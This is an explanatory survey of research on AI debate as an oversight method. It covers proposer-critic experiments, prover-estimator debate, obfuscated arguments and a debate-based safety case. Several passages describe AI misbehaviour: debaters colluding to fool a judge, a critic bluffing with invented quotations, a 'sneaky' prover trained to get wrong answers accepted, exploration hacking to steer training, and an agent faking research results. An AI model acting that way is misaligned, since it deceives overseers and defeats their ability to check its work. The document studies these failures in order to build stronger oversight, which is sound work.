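In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík warned against rewarding both debaters for a good answer or penalising both if they leave the judge confused. He gave the example of a debater who finds a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's answer. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

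Suppose the debaters are evenly matched, and the 5% improvement, from 50% to 55%, applies whenever the judge isn't confused. A debater that points out the flaw then wins 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% of the time. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a win, the debater's expected score is 0.495 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. This is more than the 0.5 it would get by keeping quiet, so it points out the flaw. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, its expected score is only 0.495, so it does better by keeping quiet.

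Kovařík argued that any departure from fully opposed rewards is likely to create a similar conflict between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' total reward. His warning was about using debate to check whether an AI's answer is safe, and he accepted that shared rewards might be useful when the aim is to improve a discussion.

Even zero-sum rewards don't guarantee that the debaters will oppose each other. Kenton and colleagues think already misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that don't yet collude and training them to compete, so that a debater gains by breaking any agreement to stay silent. Developers could then occasionally run full debates on the trained system's work to look for bad behaviour. But training can reward a debater for breaking such an agreement only if the debater sometimes breaks one.

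Debaters with opposite goals may also cooperate because they believe different things. If one wants to help a person and thinks a piece of food is chocolate, while the other wants to harm her and thinks it is poison, both will encourage her to eat it. Kovařík thought that using copies of the same model would prevent most such cases. A developer who uses two different models to avoid getting the same arguments twice would lose some of that protection.

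## Does a critic that is free to agree help the judge?

Bob, the critic in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, has to attack even Alice's correct solutions to earn reward. In proposer-critic debate, the critic can agree instead. The version that Elasky and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution, works through it and declares that it agrees or disagrees, with reasons.
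3. The two exchange rebuttals, writing at the same time in each round.
4. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, and marks the solution right or wrong.

According to its instructions, the critic loses if it disagrees with a solution the judge accepts.

If a critic has to object every time, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected. The objection may also miss the real problem. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), researchers asked five models to review flawed claims. One of the researchers checked 100 of the reviews by hand. All 100 criticised the claim, but only 44 identified the actual flaw.

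Telling a critic to be fair doesn't help if its reward depends on objecting. Kenton and colleagues told the critic, Bob, to confirm correct solutions in some runs and to make the strongest case against every solution in others. Under both sets of instructions, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When he had no real error to point to, he quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

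### Earlier work on written critiques

Researchers trained models to write critiques before testing them in this kind of debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ones that human writers had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but measurements suggested that even these models could detect flaws that their critiques left out.

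In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues did similar work on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then ranked critiques of the altered programs. They also recorded whether each critique invented a bug or complained about something trivial. Longer critiques were more likely to have these faults, so a critic can't become more useful just by writing more.

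### The 2026 experiment

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer was correct only if every cell matched. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so the debaters had no text to quote that the judge couldn't already see.

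The main comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and nobody replies. The researchers also tried showing the judge the solution without any arguments, and the solution with only the critic's first message.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For one kind of answer, right or wrong, the F1 score is

F1 = 2c / (2c + e),

where c is the number of answers of that kind that the judge classified correctly and e is the total number of mistakes the judge made on both kinds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

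In the larger Qwen pairing, for example, about 74 of every 100 programs were right and 26 were wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepted 70 of the right programs and rejected 10 of the wrong ones, making 20 mistakes. The F1 scores were 140/160 ≈ 0.88 for right answers and 20/40 = 0.50 for wrong ones, averaging 0.69. After debate, the judge accepted 71 of the right programs and rejected 17 of the wrong ones, which raised the scores to 0.92 and 0.74 and the average to 0.83.

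Accuracy rose only from 80% to 88%, because most of the programs were right and the judge already accepted nearly all of those. The researchers preferred macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges agree too readily, which barely lowers accuracy when most answers are right. A judge who accepted every answer Opus 4.6 gave to the logic puzzles would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

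Such a measure might favour judges who simply reject more answers. To check this, *When does debate help a weak judge* calculates what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's advantage was about one point with random judges and 14 points with the real ones.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
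|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. Per 100 problems, the number fell from 16 to 9 for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18 to 8 for Gemini and from 28 to 19 for Opus, while judges rejected about as many right answers as they did in consultancy.

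The Qwen gain depended partly on the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing input. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate hardly changed, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 7. The researchers consider 7 the safer estimate. They didn't repeat this check on the two logic pairings.

The critic's benefit didn't come only from more computing power. When the researchers replaced the critic with a second consultant, who defended a separate solution, the larger Qwen judge improved by 2 points, which was not significant, and the smaller one got significantly worse.

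### A counterexample the judge can check

In one programming problem, the input is a number of nodes, n, and a target, s. The program has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program ruled out targets smaller than n. But the minimum is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one node.

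Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and one trivial case, which all worked, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum without having to solve the problem. The judge rederived this minimum and tried n = 3 and s = 3. No tree with three nodes can total less than 5, but the program's check let the input through. This one small case was enough for the judge to reject the program.

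Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, failed to make an equally simple check. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when n = 0, and the critic identified that input. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for n = 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate needs a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge that sees only the solution, and a judge that checks the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony to summarise.

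Debate didn't help in two of the five pairings, and in both the critic was no better a classifier than the judge. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help.

*When does debate help a weak judge* reports how often judges who reached the right verdict did so by checking the solution themselves, based on Claude Opus's review of a sample of verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges did this at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. No person has yet confirmed Claude's labels, but a few mislabelled verdicts could not explain the large drop for gpt-oss.

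We can be less sure of the second condition than the first, because a judge can appear to check a solution and still follow the critic. In a later update to the same post, the researchers compared verdicts when the critic was right and when it was wrong. They measured recall, the share of a given kind of answer that a classifier identifies correctly. The larger Qwen judge, which had checked almost everything according to Claude's review, had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But the researchers thought that much of debate's benefit probably came from the judge simply accepting the verdicts of a better classifier.

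The error counts support the same conclusion. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's position was right on about 89% of problems, compared with 88% for the judge after a full debate, so a developer could have ignored the judge and used the critic's position as the verdict. The judge did slightly better than the critic on the logic puzzles. Relying on the critic is fine if it is honest, but developers use a judge because they can't be sure that it is.

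When a copy of the stronger debater replaced the Qwen judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy and barely changed after debate. This fits the first condition, since the critic has less to add when the judge is already good at the task.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, though. A measure unrelated to debate would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers examined more than one measure. The critic and judge in every pairing also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that a critic from another family would expose.

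The update added three pairings on mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. In one of the two, gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The consultant had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about what it was with the solution alone. The judge did clearly better with debate than with the solution alone in only four of the eight pairings.

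In an earlier study with weaker models, Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. The worst results came from programming debates between two proposers who were both wrong. The judge was right in 11% of these debates, compared with 62% when the same kind of proposers didn't interact. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other assumes that one of them is right. They later blamed much of the failure on faulty tests and ambiguous problems, since a debater can lose for writing a program that does exactly what the problem asks.

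*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that weak judges might benefit from a format in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus, which the judge then assesses. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. The authors think weak judges find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. This comparison of judges used only one pair of debaters, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

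### Are rebuttals worth having?

In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they saw only the critic's first message or the full debate. Rebuttals turned 104 of the smallest Qwen judge's rejections into acceptances and 28 of its acceptances into rejections, but its macro-F1 didn't improve. Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure for labelling answers, with one solution, one independent critique and one verdict.

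They didn't train the debaters, and rebuttals may matter more in training, where a critic has time to learn which false objections work. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting Alice reply to Bob when the judge could reason normally. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, the weakened judge stayed accurate for longer, and her solutions became nearly as accurate as they did under the normal judge without a reply. However, her replies weren't good arguments, as she began using capital letters and making accusations.

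Arcadia Alignment selected the best of many attempts instead of training, and got mixed results. Adding a rebuttal raised the accuracy of the selected solutions on programming problems and abstract puzzles. It lowered accuracy on formal proofs in the Lean language, even though the judge accepted more of the solutions. Choosing the most damaging of several critiques made little difference compared with using an ordinary one, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

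### What stops a critic from agreeing too readily?

A critic that is free to agree can endorse a wrong solution, and most of the critics' mistakes in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were of this kind. The Gemini critic endorsed about 22% of the wrong solutions it saw, the Opus critic 51% and the gpt-oss critic 53%, but the Gemini and Opus critics objected to fewer than 3% of right solutions. Critics that endorsed a wrong solution had usually accepted the proposer's interpretation of the problem and checked the solution against that.

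Models that check answers on their own have the same weakness. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models correctly identified more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Letting a minority of the models veto an answer worked better than a majority vote, but a veto can't help much when almost none of them detect the error.

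In the experiment in *When does debate help a weak judge*, only the instructions discouraged the critic from agreeing, because nobody trained it on the results. For future training, the paper proposes a reward rule. If the two sides disagree, the rule rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If they agree, it gives neither side anything when their solution is right and penalizes both when it is wrong.

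Suppose each gain or loss is 1 point, the judge is always right, and the critic thinks the solution has probability q of being wrong. Disagreeing earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and agreeing earns −q, so the critic does better to disagree whenever q is above one third. But if the judge accepts every solution that both sides endorse, agreeing loses no points, and the threshold rises to one half. The rule therefore encourages scrutiny only to the extent that the judge can catch errors both sides have missed or chosen to ignore.

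The rule may also encourage the proposer to write correct solutions that look wrong, since a correct solution earns 1 point if the critic wrongly objects and nothing if the critic agrees.

One commenter objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, and called the method a "scaffolded grader". The commenter thought research on scalable oversight should test what happens when the debaters' interests conflict. The researchers agreed that their version isn't adversarial, and said they hoped to train models on both kinds of debate.

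Other recent work trains critics directly, using problems with known answers. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, with a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't. The penalty is the same for wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting, but if 74% of solutions are right, a critic that approves everything still averages 0.48 points. The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the critic's reasoning. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic can guess a right-or-wrong verdict correctly half the time, so training rewards many critiques that reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

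A developer can instead judge a critique by what it leads to. The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if it is relevant and the stronger model reaches a correct answer after reading it. For tasks without a single right answer, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards the critic only if it identifies a real weakness, the writer follows its advice and the relevant part of the work improves. The critic therefore gets no reward for empty praise, or for correctly saying that the work needs no changes.

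*ReCrit* (2026) scores how a model's answer changes when it faces criticism. The model gets 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It loses 1 point for replacing a right answer with a wrong one and 0.1 for staying wrong. The last penalty is small because the model may be unable to solve the problem.

Most of these methods require knowing which answers are right, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Even with known answers, training a good critic may not be enough to help the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions, he learned to do this well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was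 too resistant to changing its verdict.

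## What can be proved when the two sides have different jobs?

In proposer-critic debate, one side writes a solution and the other checks it. So far, only experiments can show whether this helps the judge. Some researchers divide the work differently so that they can prove something about the outcome. Their methods come from the theory of interactive proofs, a part of computer science that studies how a weak verifier can question a powerful but untrusted prover.

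An interactive proof must meet two conditions. If a statement is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it (completeness). If it is false, any prover has only a small probability of getting the verifier to accept it (soundness). Under these conditions, a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers.

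Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the classic one-prover results work only when the computation has an exact mathematical description, such as the code of a program. Human judgement has no such description. We can ask a person a question and get an answer, but we can't read the code behind it. Theorists call this a black box or an oracle. The reason to add a second AI is that the main one-prover theorems fail for computations that consult an oracle, while the theorem about two debaters by Irving and colleagues still holds.

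The proofs also require each side to have a fixed job. In the simplest protocols, one prover always argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and the theorem has to show that whichever side is right can beat every opponent. In Kovařík and Carey's payoff table, this would make v(T, F) positive for every question the theorem covers, so a debater who could choose an answer would choose the true one. Some later protocols let the side making the claim choose its answer, but the other side still can't propose a rival answer, because its job is to test the first side's case.

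### Writing everything out and checking one step

The original theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed this assumption. Its basic protocol has three steps.

1. Alice claims that a long procedure, carried out correctly, ends in "yes". She writes out every step.
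2. Bob disputes this and names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier reads only that step and the earlier results it depends on. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and if not, Bob wins.

Some steps may need human judgement, such as whether a passage in a contract is correct. The verifier asks a person about such a step only if Bob challenges it.

If Alice's answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake, which Bob can find by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing his work with hers. If she has done everything correctly, Bob can't find a mistake, however much computing power he has. For a procedure with T steps, the honest side needs time roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the verifier needs much computation.

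The judge doesn't have to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a logic circuit in which Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means. She then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

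People often disagree, so the 2024 paper also has a version for uncertain judgements. In one example, Alice must review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. When she leaves one out, she states the probability that a person would find it flawed, say 3/4. If Bob challenges her, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

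This version works well only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the final result much. An average of many people's answers meets this condition. Whether an odd number of people said "yes" does not, because one mistaken answer flips the result. The paper measures this sensitivity by a number K, and the number of human judgements grows with K² rather than with the length of the procedure. But a number that doesn't grow can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle a single challenge, and it guarantees the honest side a win only 60% of the time. (Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.)

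In training, the debaters predict what people would say, so only the verifier's questions take up human time. After training, Bob keeps checking, and users trust Alice's output unless he objects.

The main limitation is that Alice has to write out her whole argument in a form people could check. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every part of its program works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

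### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out if Alice splits her claim into parts, Bob picks one, and they repeat this until the remaining part is simple. The prime-counting game works this way, but it relies on Bob knowing which half Alice got wrong.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when human debaters tried methods of this kind, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

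In a standard example, the debaters are given a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Both know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and widely used encryption depends on it being hard.

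Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so the lie takes her very little effort. If she splits her claim into ten parts each round and only one part contains the flaw, Bob has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it each time. His chance of following the flaw through six rounds is one in a million. The judge can't let Bob win just because he insists that a flaw exists, since he could say the same about a true claim.

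This is a direct problem for Irving and colleagues' central claim, because Alice can easily keep up the lie, but refuting it takes more computation than either debater has.

### Making Alice find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the job of finding errors to Alice, the prover, who also answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

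Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and a person then judges whether it is true. Nine times out of ten it is, and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero because she knows no more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

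The full protocol has several rounds.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob puts on her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
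4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for now, and a fixed rule works out what this implies for the main claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

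Alice can therefore gain reward when Bob's estimates contradict each other or the person's judgement at the end. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ (rho) each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) for the starting reward to 1 for the human judgement, where d is the number of times Alice splits a claim. Bob therefore loses more when his estimates have to match the truth than he gains by lying in early rounds.

### Why the argument has to be stable

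Bob can also be dishonest. Suppose Alice's answer is right and depends on ten subclaims, all of which are true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This implies that Alice's answer is certainly wrong, but his probability for each subclaim is only 10 percentage points off.

Let ρ be 4, and suppose Alice splits her argument into ten subclaims twice. By the second split, Bob can keep his estimates consistent while being only one point off on each subclaim, so he loses only 0.01 from the human judgement. If he had been honest from the start, Alice would have received the starting reward of 1/4³, or about 0.016. Bob therefore loses less by lying than by being honest. Alice could also earn more by giving the wrong answer and collecting the starting reward.

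Now suppose the answer depends on whether most published studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of those in favour. He therefore has to be off by 25 points on each supporting study, and a second split of the same kind reduces this to about 6 points. When the human judges, he loses about 0.06, four times as much as he would have lost by being honest.

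The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the main conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The two-thirds majority has a ρ of 4, and a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. Setting ρ to 10 would cover such claims, but with two splits, the starting reward would shrink to 0.001, and training would depend on very small differences in reward.

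### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has one part for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest Alice.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful.
- If Alice is right on only a share c of questions, some Bob can hold her average reward to about c/ρ^(d+1), even if her arguments are obfuscated. The theorem limits how much more computation he needs than she does.

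Alice therefore earns the most by always being right. In the paper's equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob plays the best reply to it. In any such equilibrium, Alice answers almost all questions correctly, provided she can nearly always find stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer.

An honest Alice needs stability, but Bob can defeat false answers without it. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the method may fail to reward it, but this doesn't lead it to reward false ones. Alice can make an argument stable by combining many pieces of evidence, but only if the pieces are independent. If the same mistake affects all of them, adding more doesn't help, and the protocol doesn't check for shared mistakes.

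Bob may also need a lot of extra computation. The theorem's bound on it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about a billion with ten subclaims, and would be infeasibly large with 99 studies. That is awkward because votes over many pieces of evidence are the paper's main example of a stable argument. A trained Bob might need much less computation than the bound.

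The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without showing how to find him. It starts with a Bob who guesses blindly, and it then corrects his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody could carry out this process on questions they can't answer. One commenter praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

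### Random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her argument is too sensitive to small errors, Bob can show this and win at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies support her, when most do not. She must then be wrong about at least a sixth of all the studies, so if Bob picks at random from those she says support her, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that does not. With three levels of such splits, he has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her in each debate. About 290 debates are enough to catch her with 99% probability, and each needs only one human judgement at the end. If there were 99 studies at every level, checking everything would take almost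 a million judgements.

For other kinds of argument, Bob decides how often to pick each subclaim by solving an optimisation problem based on the argument's structure. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so Alice can't beat him by making an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

The result is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, because it holds for each question rather than on average, and because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper argues that this kind of equilibrium is much easier to reach in training.

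The drawback is that Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, even when it is correct. If she says that 50 of 99 studies support her, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. According to the paper, it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on so many uncertain human judgements all being right. But a valid mathematical proof is just as sensitive, since a single false step can ruin it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

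*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any such method needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements.

If the result is stable, the second AI may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that one prover is enough if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the human judgements changed, because the verifier can then check a random sample. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of the judgements, the verifier needs on the order of 100 checks against a prover with limited computing power. They see using one prover as a way to avoid relying on two equally capable AIs, one of which has to be truthful. But their protocol needs a full description of the computation at the start, while debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go.

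### An attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models as provers and estimators on questions about the QuALITY stories, starting with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The prover defended a proposed answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the estimator, which could read the story, assigned each subclaim a probability. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge.

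The researchers trained for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts, and updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning. This schedule follows the theory, in which Bob should adapt faster than Alice.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also hardly changed from its starting model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear progress either, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%.

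Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't translate into something models can learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their results don't establish this. The prover was updated only every fifth round, at most about 20 times in the main run, so it isn't surprising that it barely changed. They also acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they never measured obfuscation.

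The rewards also differed from those in the theorem. The estimator learned from verdicts on its subclaims, whereas in the original protocol a human judgement enters only in the last round, and Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's. The experiment shows that small models can fail at the basic tasks of splitting a claim sensibly and estimating probabilities, but it doesn't show whether models that can do both would learn to be honest.

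### Helpful and sneaky provers

An earlier training method used known answers instead of a second debater. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models on school mathematics problems. They told a prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

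The aim was to produce solutions that people could check more easily. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

The sneaky prover resembles a debater assigned a false answer, except that nobody replies to it. It mainly serves to give the verifier difficult examples to learn from. Developers need the right answers to know which solutions are wrong, whereas prover-estimator debate uses the same reward rule whether or not Alice is honest.

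### What a safety case needs

The developer in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* wants to show that it can safely use a debate-trained AI agent for its own research, even though the agent might try to sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and then sends out a paper. The developer resets the data centre before the next job.

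The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind and has four main claims.

| What the developer has to show | What a proof about equilibrium can provide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Strategies with realistic computing needs can form one | Whether training finds them |
| The agent is rarely wrong in equilibrium | Its answers approximate the result of a debate that explores every argument | Whether the arguments are stable, the judges reliable and the full debate accurate |
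| The agent stays as accurate in use | Nothing | Whether continued training keeps up with new situations |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Nothing | How much harm a few errors could do |

For the first claim, the sketch gives only weak evidence that gradient descent will work. Fast methods exist for finding equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far too big to write out this way.

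A model might also prevent training from reaching the equilibrium by never trying certain strategies, a problem called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it, and training can't reinforce an argument he never makes. One proposed test for Alice is to keep her unchanged and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The sketch treats the lack of a reliable test as a major gap.

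The second claim holds only if the people who judge the final subclaims make few consistent mistakes that debaters could learn to exploit. Even in a debate that explored every argument, Alice might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each looks true on its own but together they don't support her conclusion. Questioning separate copies of Alice could expose this, but prover-estimator debate has no such step. The sketch also leaves the evidence for stability blank.

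The theorem for prover-estimator debate limits only the average error rate, so the third and fourth claims need separate support. The sketch proposes to keep debating and retraining while the agent works, and to use the agent only where a few bad actions can't do much damage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them, or ten, are bad. That is probably too few to sabotage the research if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but a 1% error rate is far too high if one is enough. The sketch treats each remaining error as if the agent had chosen it to cause as much harm as possible.

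The later protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* would help with some of these problems. Its guarantee applies to each question, and Bob's best strategy no longer depends on what Alice does, which makes the training problem easier. The protocol still relies on accurate human judgements and stable arguments, and the paper doesn't test it on trained models.
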